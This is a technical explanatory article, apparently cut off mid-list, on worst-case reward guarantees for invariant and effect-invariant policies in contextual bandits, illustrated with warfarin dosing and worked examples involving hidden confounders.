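# Worst-case guarantees for invariant policies in environments unseen during training

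## What does a worst-case guarantee over unseen environments claim?

In statistics and machine learning, a policy is a rule that chooses an action, or assigns a probability to each action, based on variables observed beforehand, called the context. For example, a clinic may set a drug dose from a patient's age and weight, or a website may pick an advertisement from a visitor's history. Each action is followed by a reward, a number that measures how well the decision turned out. If an action affects its own reward but does not affect the next context, the problem is a contextual bandit.

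Researchers usually learn a policy from records of past contexts, actions and rewards. Other people then use it in another hospital or country. Each setting is an environment, with its own distribution of contexts and rewards. The records come from a few training environments, and all the others are unseen. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021), a paper on prediction, gives the example of a medical benchmark where the full set of environments is every possible hospital, and data exist for only a finite number of them.

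A worst-case guarantee is a mathematical statement about the lowest expected reward a policy can get in any environment in a stated set, including environments with no recorded data. A good score on new data from the training hospitals is much weaker because it only measures performance at those hospitals.

### Environments, causes and hidden variables

As a real example, *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) studies dosing of the blood thinner warfarin, using records of about 5,700 patients from 21 research groups on four continents. The context is the patient's demographic, clinical and genetic features, the action is a low, medium or high dose, and the reward depends on how the chosen dose compares with the one that suits the patient. The environments are four clusters of research groups, which stand in for continents.

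Now suppose a clinic has no genetic test. The genes still influence how well a dose works, and they may also influence something the clinic does measure. An unobserved variable that affects both a context variable and the reward is a hidden confounder. The more familiar kind of confounding is between treatment and outcome. In the standard example, given in *Causality and Distribution Shift* (Thams, 2022), the sickest patients get the largest doses, so a plain comparison of doses and outcomes can understate what the drug does. In the bandit problem here, the policy chooses the action from observed variables only, so the confounding is between context and reward instead. A measurement may predict the reward only because it is correlated with the hidden variable, and that correlation may differ in the next hospital.

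To reason about such changes, theorists use a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the rest unchanged. Intervening on a variable can give a very different result from conditioning on it. In a small model that Thams works through, a treatment adds θ to the outcome, but treated and untreated cases differ by about θ + 0.8 because a common cause raises both treatment and outcome. When an intervention sets the treatment, the difference is θ.

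Two environments can then be the same causal model under different interventions. Saengkyongam and colleagues let an environment change how the context and the hidden variables arise, but keep the equation for the reward the same everywhere. They also require every context possible in one environment to be possible in the others, so a policy never has to extrapolate to a kind of context absent from training.

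### A worked example

A simplified version of an example by Saengkyongam and colleagues has two context variables and one hidden one. Let U, N₁ and N₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let

X₁ = kU + N₁ and X₂ = N₂.

The policy can use X₁ and X₂, but U is hidden. Action 0 has an expected reward of X₂ + U and action 1 has the negative of that, so action 0 is better exactly when X₂ + U is positive. X₁ is a noisy reading of U. Only the coupling strength k, which sets how strongly and in which direction X₁ follows U, differs between environments.

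With unlimited training data from one environment where k = 1, the best estimate of U from X₁ is X₁/2. The expected payoff of action 0 is then X₂ + X₁/2, so the best policy takes action 0 when this sum is positive.

What does that policy earn at some other k? Write W = X₂ + X₁/2 for the quantity that the policy checks and Z = X₂ + U for the payoff of action 0. The policy earns Z when W is positive and −Z when it is negative, which makes its expected reward the mean of sign(W)·Z. Since W and Z are jointly normal with mean zero, Z splits into a multiple of W and a remainder that is independent of W and averages out. What is left is

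√(2/π) · Cov(W, Z) / sd(W).

The covariance is 1 + k/2 and the variance of W is (k² + 5)/4, so the expected reward is √(2/π) · (2 + k)/√(k² + 5). At k = −1 this is 0.798 × 1/√6, or about 0.33.

| Coupling k | Policy trained at k = 1 | Policy using only the sign of X₂ | Best policy for that k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| −3 | −0.21 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

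A policy that takes action 0 whenever X₂ is positive earns √(2/π), about 0.80, at every k, because k affects neither X₂ nor its relationship to the reward. X₂ alone is an invariant set, which is a set of context variables such that the reward distribution given those variables is the same in every environment. A context-free policy, which takes the same action whatever the context, earns 0. The trained policy earns more than the X₂ policy only when k exceeds 1/4, and it earns less than the context-free policy when k is below −2.

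### Worst-case value and its neighbours

The worst-case value of a policy π over a set of environments E is the infimum of its expected reward,

V(π) = inf over e in E of the expected reward of π in e.

The infimum is the greatest number that the expected reward never falls below. The policy need not have that expected reward in any environment. If k can be any real number, the trained policy's expected reward falls towards −0.80 but never reaches it as k goes to minus infinity.

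A worst-case guarantee is incomplete unless it states the set of environments E, because the worst-case value depends on that set. The trained policy has a worst-case value of 0.71 for k between 0 and 1, but −0.21 for k between −3 and 1. The guarantee covers a particular hospital only if that hospital belongs to E.

Average performance can rank the policies in the opposite order. If nine environments in ten have k = 1 and the tenth has k = −3, the trained policy averages about 0.86 and the X₂ policy 0.80. A policy that fails rarely enough can still score well on average, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for sequential decisions. In its example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works nearly as well in training as "go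 to the cheese". If total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and mazes where the two goals conflict make up at most a share ε of training, then some policy that heads for the corner in every maze has a training average within ε of the best possible.

The lowest score among the training environments also doesn't establish how badly a policy can do in unseen ones. If the training records come from k = 1 and k = 2, the policy in the table's second column earns 0.98 and 1.06, so its worst training score is well above the X₂ policy's 0.80. Those two scores give no sign that it earns −0.21 at k = −3.

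Regret is how far a policy's expected reward falls below that of the best policy for the same environment. At k = −3, the best policy uses X₁ with its sign reversed and has an expected reward of 1.10. The trained policy has a regret of 1.31 in that environment, and the X₂ policy, though steady, has a regret of 0.30.

In this example both criteria favour X₂, but they can favour different choices, as *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows for prediction. Suppose one distribution always produces 0.1 and the other is a fair coin that lands on 0 or 1. A forecaster must guess either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error. The guess 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.04 on the first distribution and 0.29 on the second, while 0.6 has expected losses of 0.25 and 0.26. The guess 0.6 therefore has the smaller maximum loss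 (0.26 against 0.29), but 0.3 has a much smaller maximum regret (0.03 against 0.21). Any guess has an expected loss of at least 0.25 on the coin, and this unavoidable noise dominates the comparison of raw losses.

Agarwal and Zhang do not conclude that regret is always the better criterion. In their second example, one option has losses of 0.5 on one distribution and 0.9 on another, while a second option has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4, respectively. Worst-case regret narrowly favors the first option, which is arguably the wrong choice. Saengkyongam and colleagues state their guarantees for invariant policies in terms of worst-case value, so a policy that satisfies them may still earn much less reward than it could in a particular environment.

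### Why training data alone guarantee nothing

Suppose two worlds share the training environment k = 1, and each has one unseen environment with the same contexts. In world A, the rewards in the unseen environment are as before. In world B, they are reversed, so action 0 yields the negative of X₂ + U and action 1 yields X₂ + U. The training data have the same distribution in both worlds, regardless of sample size, so any learning method produces the same policy, or the same distribution over policies, in both. If the resulting reward in the unseen environment is v in world A, it is −v in world B. One of these is at most 0, so no method can guarantee more than 0 across both worlds, and a context-free policy already achieves 0 without any data.

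The same problem arises in a much milder pair of worlds, where the reward equation stays fixed and the new hospital does not reverse the effect of every drug. Suppose the unseen environment has k = 1 in world A and k = −1 in world B, and consider a patient with X₂ = 0 and X₁ = 2. The expected value of U is 1 in world A and −1 in world B, so the better action flips, and choosing the wrong one lowers the expected reward by 2 in either world. If a policy takes action 0 with probability q, it loses 2(1 − q) on average in world A and 2q in world B. These losses add up to 2, so this patient loses at least 1 on average in at least one of the worlds. Only rewards from the new environment could distinguish the two worlds, because X₁ and X₂ have the same joint distribution at k = 1 and k = −1.

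*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for a different task, in which an automated search tests programs in a source environment and people then run the winner in a target environment. The proof uses two hypotheses under which every program gives the same observations in the source, but a different program is best in the target, by at least Δ. Because the search cannot distinguish the hypotheses, its final choice has the same distribution under both. It cannot choose each of the two best programs with probability above one half, so its expected regret in the target is at least Δ/2 under at least one hypothesis. More testing in the source does not lower this bound.

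The argument belongs to the family of No Free Lunch theorems. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove one by counting. Suppose a learner is trying to identify a function from the numbers 0 to 18 into the same numbers, and has seen it map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are split evenly among the 19 possible values at 0. The rule f(x) = x gives 0 there. The rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken modulo 19, also fits the observations but gives 9. Most people prefer the first rule, probably with good reason, but the three observations alone don't justify that preference.

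Experience with many earlier problems is not enough alone to show which rules tend to hold. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to whole problems and find that even if each past problem reveals its entire function, every function remains equally represented among the possibilities for the next. Similarly, full knowledge of a hundred hospitals does not by itself constrain the hundred-and-first. More training environments help only in combination with an assumption about how environments resemble one another.

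In some models the loss can be arbitrarily large. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) studies the prediction of an outcome Y from a variable X when a hidden variable H influences both. H equals a scale σ times a noise term, but the training equations divide H by σ, so no amount of training data can reveal σ. If an intervention then sets X to a multiple of H, the prediction error includes a term proportional to (β − b)σ, where β is the true causal coefficient of X and b is the coefficient the predictor uses. For any b other than β, and any bound on the error, some model that fits the training data perfectly has a σ large enough to exceed that bound. Setting b equal to β removes this term, but no single coefficient comes close to the best worst-case error in every model compatible with the training data.

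Every guarantee about unseen environments therefore needs an assumption that links them to the seen ones. In the worked example, the assumption is that only k varies. The X₂ policy's guarantee of 0.80 depends on it, and world B violates it by reversing the payoffs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a different kind of assumption, that the training process can generate the mazes in which the two goals conflict and has a reliable reward signal there. Thams describes the belief behind most causal methods, that a drug's effect is more stable between populations than doctors' habits in allocating it, as an assumption.

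Data can sometimes provide evidence against such an assumption, but only if the training environments differ in the relevant respect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that if they all share the same shortcut, nobody can learn from the data that the shortcut is unstable. In the example, ten training hospitals that all have k = 1 provide no more evidence of instability than one would. Some assumptions are too weak to determine the worst case exactly but still confine it to a range, which is known as partial identification.

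A bound is vacuous if it is no better than one that holds for every policy without any data. If rewards always lie between 0 and 1, a guarantee that the reward will be at least 0 is vacuous, and so is a guarantee that regret will not exceed 1. In the worked example, no policy can lose more on average than the mean absolute value of X₂ + U, which is 2/√π or about 1.13, so a guarantee that a learned policy's worst-case value is at least −1.13 would be vacuous. The trained policy's floor of −0.80 over all real k is not vacuous, but it is still a poor reason to use the policy, since giving every patient the same dose would have a floor of 0.

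## How does invariance across environments narrow the choice of policies?

In the worked example, X₂ alone was an invariant set, and the policy that used only X₂ earned the same at every k. Invariance methods find such sets and consider only policies that use them. The idea began as a way to find causes rather than choose policies, and the main results date from 2016 to 2023.

### Finding causes by looking for stability

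*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015; journal version 2016) proposed a method, usually called invariant causal prediction, for finding the direct causes of an outcome Y from data gathered in several environments. It relies on the fact that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same when other variables change, as long as nothing interferes with the equation for Y itself.

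Suppose Y = C + D + noise, with C and D independent. An environment may change how often each value of C and D occurs, but when C = 1 and D = 3, Y still has a mean of 4 and the same spread. Most other sets of variables lack this property. With D alone, for example, if the mean of C rises from 0 to 3, the mean of Y rises by 3 at every value of D. A consequence of Y, such as a symptom, is also unreliable, because the relationship between the measured symptom and Y changes when a hospital measures the symptom less accurately.

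The method tests every set of variables and keeps each set for which the distribution of Y given those variables is the same in all the observed environments. With high probability, the full set of direct causes is among those kept, in which case any variable that appears in every kept set is a direct cause. In data from gene-knockout experiments, Peters and colleagues found a gene whose activity varied clearly more after knockouts of other genes than in undisturbed cells. The difference was no longer significant once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, so the second gene remained a candidate cause.

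Peters and colleagues mainly treat the case where no hidden confounder affects the outcome. Policies raise two further problems. First, the action depends on the context and influences the reward, so the choice of policy can create or remove links between context and reward. Second, hidden confounders are the main reason to care about invariance when choosing a policy.

### A bandit with many environments

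Saengkyongam and colleagues carried the idea over to contextual bandits in 2021. Their model has four equations, for the hidden variables U, the context X, the action A and the reward R:

U = s_e(X, U, noise)

X = h_e(X, U, noise)

A = g_π(X, noise)

R = f(X, U, A, noise)

U and X can each stand for several variables, so one context variable may depend on another, but there are no causal loops. The subscript e marks the equations that may differ between environments, and π marks the equation the policy determines. The reward equation has neither subscript. The noise terms are independent of one another and keep the same distributions throughout.

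The policy cannot use U, so what the context reveals about the reward can still differ between environments. In the worked example, the expected reward of action 0 given both context variables is

X₂ + kX₁/(k² + 1).

The second term changes with k, but it disappears if the policy looks only at X₂.

### Reading invariance from a graph

In larger models, such variables are easier to find from a graph. Each variable has an arrow to every variable it directly affects, and an extra node e, for the environment, has an arrow to each variable whose equation changes between environments. The worked example has arrows from U to X₁ and R, from X₁ to A, from X₂ to A and R, from A to R, and from e to X₁.

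A path is any chain of arrows between two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a set S blocks a path in either of two cases:

- The path contains a variable in S that is not a collider. A collider is a variable at which two arrows on the path meet head to head, as in V → W ← Z.
- The path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in S.

A set of variables S d-separates two nodes if it blocks every path between them, and in a structural causal model the two nodes are then independent given S. Saengkyongam and colleagues call a set S of context variables invariant if it d-separates e from R in the graph where only the variables in S have arrows to A.

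For S = {X₂}, this means deleting the arrow from X₁ to A. The only remaining path from the environment to the reward is e → X₁ ← U → R. This path is blocked because X₁ is a collider and is not in S, so {X₂} is invariant. If S contains X₁, the path opens. Knowing k alone gives no information about U, but knowing both k and X₁ does, and U affects the reward. No set that contains X₁ is therefore invariant, even though X₁ has no effect of its own on the reward.

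The deleted arrow matters because a policy that uses X₁ can make X₂ look unstable. Suppose a clinic collected its records with the policy trained at k = 1, which takes action 0 when X₂ + X₁/2 is positive. Patients with X₂ = 0 then have an average reward of √(2/π) · k/√(k² + 1), which is 0.56 at k = 1 and −0.56 at k = −1. The average differs between environments because the environment influenced X₁, which influenced the action. A test of whether X₂ is invariant therefore has to correct for the policy that chose the recorded actions.

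Invariant variables also don't need a stable distribution. In the original version of the example, the environment shifts the mean of X₂ as well. Conditioning on X₂ blocks the new path e → X₂ → R, so {X₂} remains invariant. The expected reward of patients with the same X₂ stays fixed, but the policy's value changes. If the mean of X₂ moves from 0 to 1, the average reward from taking action 0 whenever X₂ is positive rises from 0.80 to about 1.17.

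Invariance also allows some variables that share a hidden cause with the reward. Suppose the clinic also measures X₃ = U + N₃, where N₃ is another independent standard normal variable. This equation is the same in every environment. X₃ is confounded with the reward in the same way as X₁, but e has no arrow to it, so {X₂, X₃} is invariant. The best policy using this set takes action 0 when X₂ + X₃/2 is positive, and it earns 0.98 at every k. A search for direct causes would not select X₃, because it does not cause the reward, but leaving it out lowers the reward by 0.18.

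Saengkyongam and colleagues consider models in which every hidden variable directly affects the reward. They exclude each context variable that the environment changes directly and that shares a hidden cause with the reward, along with everything downstream of it. They prove that if any invariant set exists, the remaining context variables form an invariant set that contains all the others.

Sometimes no invariant set exists. If X₁ had its own effect on the reward, leaving it out would leave the path e → X₁ → R open, and including it would open the path through U. This could easily happen in medicine, for example if a hospital's practices and an unrecorded illness both influence a patient's weight, and both the weight and the illness affect the outcome.

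### When someone knows the graph

Research on transportability assumes we know the graph and where environments may differ. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) use an S-admissible set, the counterpart of an invariant set in this research. Given such a set, the distribution of the outcome under each action is the same in the source and target environments. Combined with extra measurements, this lets them learn a policy for one specified target, even when a hidden variable affected both the recorded actions and their rewards. Saengkyongam and colleagues assume knowledge of neither the graph nor what changes, so they have to look for invariance in the data. They aim for a good worst case over many possible targets.

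In *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025) ask the user for the direct causes of each uncertain variable and for limits on how strong the effects can be. Their algorithm then searches for the policy with the best worst case within those limits. They describe knowing the direct causes as their strongest assumption, but find it reasonable in fields such as medicine, where trials and earlier studies have established much of the causal structure. In the worked example, the user would supply limits on k, and using X₁ would beat ignoring it if those limits kept k above 1/4.

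### The smaller class of policies

The central lemma of Saengkyongam and colleagues is that if a policy uses only the variables in an invariant set S, its expected reward given those variables is the same in every environment. In the worked example, a policy that takes action 0 with probability q when X₂ = x has an expected reward of (2q − 1)x for those patients, whatever the value of k.

To prove this, we can take any two environments and let a coin toss decide which one a patient comes from, which makes the environment a random variable. Since S d-separates the environment from the reward, the reward is independent of the coin toss given the variables in S, so its distribution given those variables is the same in both environments. This holds for every pair, so the result also covers infinite sets of environments.

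The best action for each value of the invariant variables S is therefore also the same in every environment. A new hospital may see more patients with some values and fewer with others, but the best action for each patient, given only those variables, does not change. So a policy that is best in training among all policies using S is also the best of them in every unseen environment.

Requiring invariance limits the search to policies that use only variables in an invariant set, which usually rules out most policies. With ten yes-or-no context variables and two actions, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. If the largest invariant set has three of those variables, 2⁸ = 256 policies remain. Context-free policies always remain, because a policy doesn't have to use every variable it is allowed to use.

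This reduction alone does not prove that the best remaining policy has the best worst case among all policies. A discarded policy could do better if X₁ were informative in every environment, so proving optimality requires further assumptions about which environments exist.

### Why invariance is unnecessary when nothing relevant is hidden

Suppose the clinic buys the genetic test and can now observe U. The best policy takes action 0 when X₂ + U is positive and earns about 1.13 at every k. X₁ adds nothing once U is known, and a learner with enough data will learn this without comparing environments.

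Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that a learner can ignore the differences between environments if the full context d-separates the environment from the reward. The expected reward of each action in each context is then the same in every environment, so the learner can pool the training data and choose the action with the highest expected reward in each context. This policy is best in every environment, so it also has the best worst-case value. Data from a single environment would in principle be enough, provided that every context can occur there and the records include every action in each context. Because the full context is itself an invariant set in this case, requiring invariance does not narrow the class of policies.

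Their proof also bounds the effect of estimation errors. If the estimated reward of every action in every context is within c of the true value, the learned policy's worst-case value is within 2c of the best possible. Estimates accurate to 0.05 therefore lower the worst-case value by at most 0.10, even when environments with no recorded data are included.

The condition allows some hidden variables. One that affects only the reward is harmless if its distribution is the same in every environment, and so is a confounder whose relationship to the context never changes. Pooling becomes a problem when a shift between environments changes what can be inferred from the context about the hidden variables that affect the reward.

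### When only the effect of the action is stable

Requiring the whole reward distribution to be stable across environments is often too strict. One hospital may have better nursing than another, so its patients recover faster whichever drug they receive. No set of patient measurements is then invariant, but the same drug may still be best for similar patients in both hospitals.

Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, therefore use a weaker condition. They fix one action as a baseline and define the effect of any other action as its expected reward minus that of the baseline, among patients with the same values of the variables in S. S is an effect-invariant set if these effects are the same in every environment. Whether S qualifies doesn't depend on which action is the baseline, because the difference in expected reward between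 any two actions equals the difference between their effects.

An equivalent condition is that the expected reward of action a, given that the variables in S have the value x, splits into two parts:

expected reward = ψ(x, a) + ν(x, e).

Here ψ is the effect of the action, which is the same in all environments, and ν is a main effect, which may vary between environments but does not depend on the action. ν cancels out of any comparison between two actions for the same patient. Every invariant set is also effect-invariant, but some effect-invariant sets are not invariant, so requiring only effect-invariance can leave more policies to choose from. Effect-invariance also allows the environment to change the reward equation directly, as long as the change does not depend on the action.

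The paper's main example has two environments, e = 1 and e = −1. A hidden variable U is standard normal, the context is X = eU + noise, and the treatment T is 0 or 1. The reward is

Y = 2e + X + U + T(1 + X) + noise,

where all the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. Given X = x, the expected value of U is ex/2. Without treatment, the expected reward is therefore 2 + 1.5x in the first environment and −2 + 0.5x in the second. Treatment adds 1 + x in both.

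| X | Environment | Reward without treatment | Reward with treatment | Effect of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e = 1 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 1 | e = −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −2 | e = 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −2 | e = −1 | −3 | −4 | −1 |

No invariant set exists here, because e appears in the reward equation. The set {X} is effect-invariant, and the best policy that uses X treats a patient whenever X exceeds −1. Saengkyongam and colleagues tested {X} for both conditions on a sample from this model. The test of full invariance gave a p-value of 0.01, so a departure this strong would occur in about one in a hundred samples if {X} were fully invariant. The test of effect-invariance gave 0.64, which is no evidence against it. A high p-value cannot prove that a condition holds, but here effect-invariance follows from the equations.

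Effect-invariance, the weaker condition, can guarantee how much a policy gains over a fixed action, but it cannot by itself keep the reward above any particular level. In both environments, treating everyone adds 1 to the average reward compared with never treating, and treating only patients with X above −1 adds about 1.20. But that second policy's average reward is 3.20 in the first environment and −0.80 in the second.

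Confounding is also less of an obstacle. In this example, the link between the hidden confounder U and X reverses between the environments, but U raises the reward equally with and without treatment. A hidden variable can cause a problem when it changes the effect of the action. Suppose treatment adds 1 + 0.5V + 0.5H, where V is observed and H is hidden, independent of V and has mean zero. On average, treatment then adds 1 + 0.5V for patients with the same V, so {V} is effect-invariant. If the clinic also uses a noisy reading of H whose relationship to H varies between environments, the estimated effect varies too. More generally, the observed variables that modify the effect form an effect-invariant set if the hidden variables that modify it are independent of them and have the same distribution in every environment.

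In the original worked example, action 0 is better than action 1 by 2(X₂ + U), so U changes the effect. Effect-invariance therefore does not relax the restriction there, and the policy must still exclude X₁.

### Why it is not enough for the best action to agree

A policy only has to select the best action, so requiring equal effects across environments may seem stricter than necessary. For sequential decisions, Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, instead look for a summary of the agent's observations such that one rule for choosing actions from it is optimal in all training environments. In one of their tasks, a robot has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The keys are red and green in training and other colours in the test. A summary that leaves out colour allows the same rule to work for any key.

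Their algorithm did better than standard methods in unseen environments on this task, on a control problem with distracting observations, and on a simulated door-opening task. They do not prove a bound for unseen environments.

Even if the best action were the same in all unseen environments, the policy built on it could have a poor worst case. Saengkyongam and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that effect-invariance implies agreement on the best action, but that agreement alone is not enough for their theorems. For example, let X₂ and X₃ be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with probability one half, and let action 1 be better than action 0 by bX₂ + cX₃. One environment has b = 4 and c = 0, and another has b = 1 and c = 5. If only X₂ is observed, the expected advantage of action 1 is bX₂, so the best choice in both environments is to take action 1 when X₂ = 1. The table gives this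 policy's average gain over always taking action 0.

| Policy | b = 4, c = 0 | b = 1, c = 5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 when X₂ = 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Action 1 when X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The best action given X₂ is the same in both environments, but its benefit falls from 4 in one to 1 in the other. So the policy based on X₂ makes the best use of X₂ in both environments, but a policy that also uses X₃ has twice its worst-case gain.

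If {X₂} were effect-invariant, b would have to be the same in both environments. With b = 4, the X₂ policy would gain 2 in each. In the environment where c = 0, X₃ is useless and no policy can gain more than 2, so no policy could have a better worst case.

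## What has been proved about the worst case?

If an unstable variable is unrelated to the reward in some environment, no policy can use that variable to increase its reward there. In 2021, Saengkyongam and colleagues used this idea to prove that, under certain conditions, an invariant policy has the highest worst-case value of all policies, invariant or not. They also proved two weaker results that need fewer assumptions.

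All three results concern contextual bandits with a finite number of actions. They assume that the reward equation is the same in every environment, that every context possible in one environment is possible in all of them, and that at least one invariant set exists. They also assume that the invariant sets and the expected rewards in training are known, so they do not account for errors from limited data. Let π* be the invariant policy with the highest total expected reward over the training environments.

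| What π* achieves | Further assumptions |
|---|---|
| The highest worst-case value among invariant policies | Every hidden variable directly affects the reward |
| At least the reward of the best context-free policy, in every environment | None |
| The highest worst-case value among all policies | Every hidden variable directly affects the reward, and each environment has a confounding-removing counterpart with the same context distribution |

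### The best of the invariant policies

For a single invariant set S, the result follows from the central lemma. Among policies that use S, the one that is best in training is also best in every other environment, so it has the highest worst-case value.

This step requires every context to be possible in training. Suppose that in the worked example X₂ were always positive in the training hospitals. Taking action 0 for every patient would then be one of the best policies that use X₂, because the negative values at which action 0 is wrong would never occur in training. In a new hospital where X₂ averages −1, this policy would earn −1, while always taking action 1 would earn 1.

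If there are several invariant sets and one contains all the others, a policy should use the largest. It can ignore any of the variables in that set, so the best policy using the largest set is at least as good, in every environment, as the best policy using any smaller one. A clinic that also measures X₃, the stable reading of U, should therefore use {X₂, X₃} rather than X₂ alone.

The assumption about hidden variables guarantees that a largest invariant set exists. Without it, there may not be one. Saengkyongam and colleagues give an example with four context variables and two hidden variables that affect the context but not the reward. Two different pairs of context variables are invariant sets in this example, but no set of three or four is. The reward a policy can get by using a pair depends on how the variables in that pair are distributed, which can change between environments. The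 pair that gives the better policy in training may therefore give the worse one in a new hospital, so the training data alone are not enough to choose between them.

### At least as good as a fixed action

The comparison with context-free policies does not need a largest invariant set. Whichever invariant set π* uses, π* is in every environment the best policy that uses that set. Context-free policies count as policies using that set, so π* earns at least as much as any of them.

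This holds in each environment separately, which makes it more useful in one respect than a statement about worst-case values. Suppose that environments in the worked example can also change the spread of X₂. If the standard deviation of X₂ is s, the average reward of the X₂ policy is 0.80s. When s can be arbitrarily close to 0, the worst-case value of this policy is 0, the same as for a context-free policy. Comparing only worst-case values would then give no reason to use X₂, even though using it raises the average reward in every hospital.

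The policy trained on both variables at k = 1 has no such guarantee, as its loss at k = −3 showed.

### The best of all policies

To compare π* with policies that are not invariant, Saengkyongam and colleagues need an assumption about which environments exist. Some context variables, such as X₁ in the worked example, are unstable, meaning they cannot belong to any invariant set. In a confounding-removing environment, these variables carry no information about the hidden variables. The theorem assumes that for every environment e in the set E, there is a confounding-removing environment f, also in E, with the same context distribution.

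The proof compares an arbitrary policy π with π* by moving from e to f and back:

1. Since f is in E, the worst-case value of π is at most what π earns in f.
2. In f, the unstable variables say nothing about the reward once the action and the invariant variables are known. Using them is like tossing a coin to choose the action. So π earns no more in f than π* does.
3. The invariant variables have the same distribution in e and f, and the reward depends on them in the same way. So π* earns the same in both.

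The worst-case value of π is therefore at most the reward of π* in e. Since e could be any environment in E, the worst-case value of π is also at most that of π*.

In the worked example, X₁ has variance 2 in the training environment, where k = 1. In the confounding-removing counterpart, X₁ still has variance 2 but is independent of U. The trained policy takes action 0 when W = X₂ + X₁/2 is positive. The covariance between W and the payoff X₂ + U is now 1, and the variance of W is 1.5, so the policy earns

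√(2/π) · 1/√1.5 ≈ 0.65.

The X₂ policy earns 0.80 there, and no policy can earn more, because X₂ is the only useful information left in the context. The trained policy's advantage at k = 1, where it earns 0.98 against 0.80, therefore does not improve its worst case. For a general k, the trained policy's reward in the counterpart is √(2/π) · 2/√(k² + 5). At k = 3 it earns 1.07, more than in training, but only 0.43 in the counterpart.

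Step 2 also needs the assumption about hidden variables. In the model with two invariant pairs, every context variable belongs to some invariant set, so no variable counts as unstable. Every environment is then confounding-removing by definition, and E could consist of a single environment. A policy using all four variables might do better in that environment than any invariant policy, so the theorem would be false without the assumption.

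The counterpart has to match the original environment because some hospitals have easier patients than others. Suppose E contains only two hospitals. In hospital A, X₂ averages 1 and k = 0, so X₁ is uninformative. In hospital B, X₂ averages 0 and k = 1.

| Policy | Hospital A | Hospital B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the sign of X₂ | 1.17 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Trained on both variables at k = 1 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

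Hospital A is confounding-removing, and the X₂ policy does better there. But both policies get more reward in A than in B, so B determines the worst case, and X₁ is useful in B. Adding a third hospital where X₂ averages 0 and X₁ is uninformative would reverse the ranking.

The three steps of the proof require only that the invariant variables have the same distribution in e and f, which is a weaker condition than the theorem's. This is why k = 0 can be the counterpart of every other k in the original worked example, where the distribution of X₂ does not depend on k. X₁ has a smaller variance at k = 0 than at k = 1, but this does not affect the X₂ policy's reward.

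The assumption concerns E, the set of environments that the guarantee has to cover, so nobody needs to have observed a confounding-removing environment. Someone who wants protection against a hospital of this kind can include it in E. If no real hospital resembles it, though, the protection may reduce reward without any benefit.

### A ranking without a reward level

The theorems compare policies with one another, so a policy can have the highest worst-case value and still earn very little. The X₂ policy's minimum of 0.80 depends on the extra assumption that X₂ has the same distribution everywhere. In a hospital where the standard deviation of X₂ is 0.1, the policy earns only 0.08.

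In some models, all policies tie for the highest worst-case value. In the original example of Saengkyongam and colleagues, the coefficient of X₂ in the reward can differ between actions. Suppose both coefficients equal 1, so the reward is X₂ + U for action 0 and X₂ − U for action 1, and environments can shift the mean of X₂ by any amount. Negative shifts can then lower the reward of every policy without limit, so every policy has a worst-case value of minus infinity.

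The guarantee is also weak when the only invariant set is the empty one. Suppose the clinic in the worked example can measure X₁ but not X₂. The empty set is invariant because the reward of each action, averaged over all patients, has the same distribution at every k. The set {X₁} is not invariant. The invariant policies are then exactly the context-free ones, and π* is the best of these, with an expected reward of 0. A policy that takes action 0 whenever X₁ is positive earns 0.56 at k = 1 and −0.56 at k = −1. If E includes the confounding-removing counterparts, the theorem shows that no policy has a worst-case value above 0. But the clinic could have found π* by comparing the average results of the two treatments, without any analysis of invariance.

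Even this guarantee requires an invariant set. If the unmeasured X₂ averages m in a hospital, action 0 earns m on average and action 1 earns −m. When m varies between hospitals, the better fixed action varies too, so the empty set is not invariant and none of the three theorems applies.

### Measuring the gain over a baseline

The tie at minus infinity arises because a shift that lowers every policy's reward equally still lowers each policy's worst-case reward. In their 2023 paper on effect-invariance, Saengkyongam and colleagues avoid this by choosing one action as a baseline and measuring how much more reward a policy gets than always taking that action would.

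They also assume that the clinic can see the contexts of patients at the new hospital, though not their rewards. The worst case is then over the environments that have this same context distribution:

worst-case gain of π = inf over those environments of (expected reward of π − expected reward of the baseline).

Because the test contexts are available, this version does not need a largest invariant set. For each effect-invariant set, the clinic finds the best action for every value of the set's variables and averages the effects of those actions over the new hospital's patients. It then uses the set with the highest average. In the model with two invariant pairs, the clinic would learn which pair is more useful at the new hospital.

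The resulting policy has two guarantees, which parallel the earlier ones. It earns at least as much at the new hospital as the best context-free policy, provided that:

- an effect-invariant set exists;
- the recorded policies gave every action a positive probability in every context, and every context can occur in every environment;
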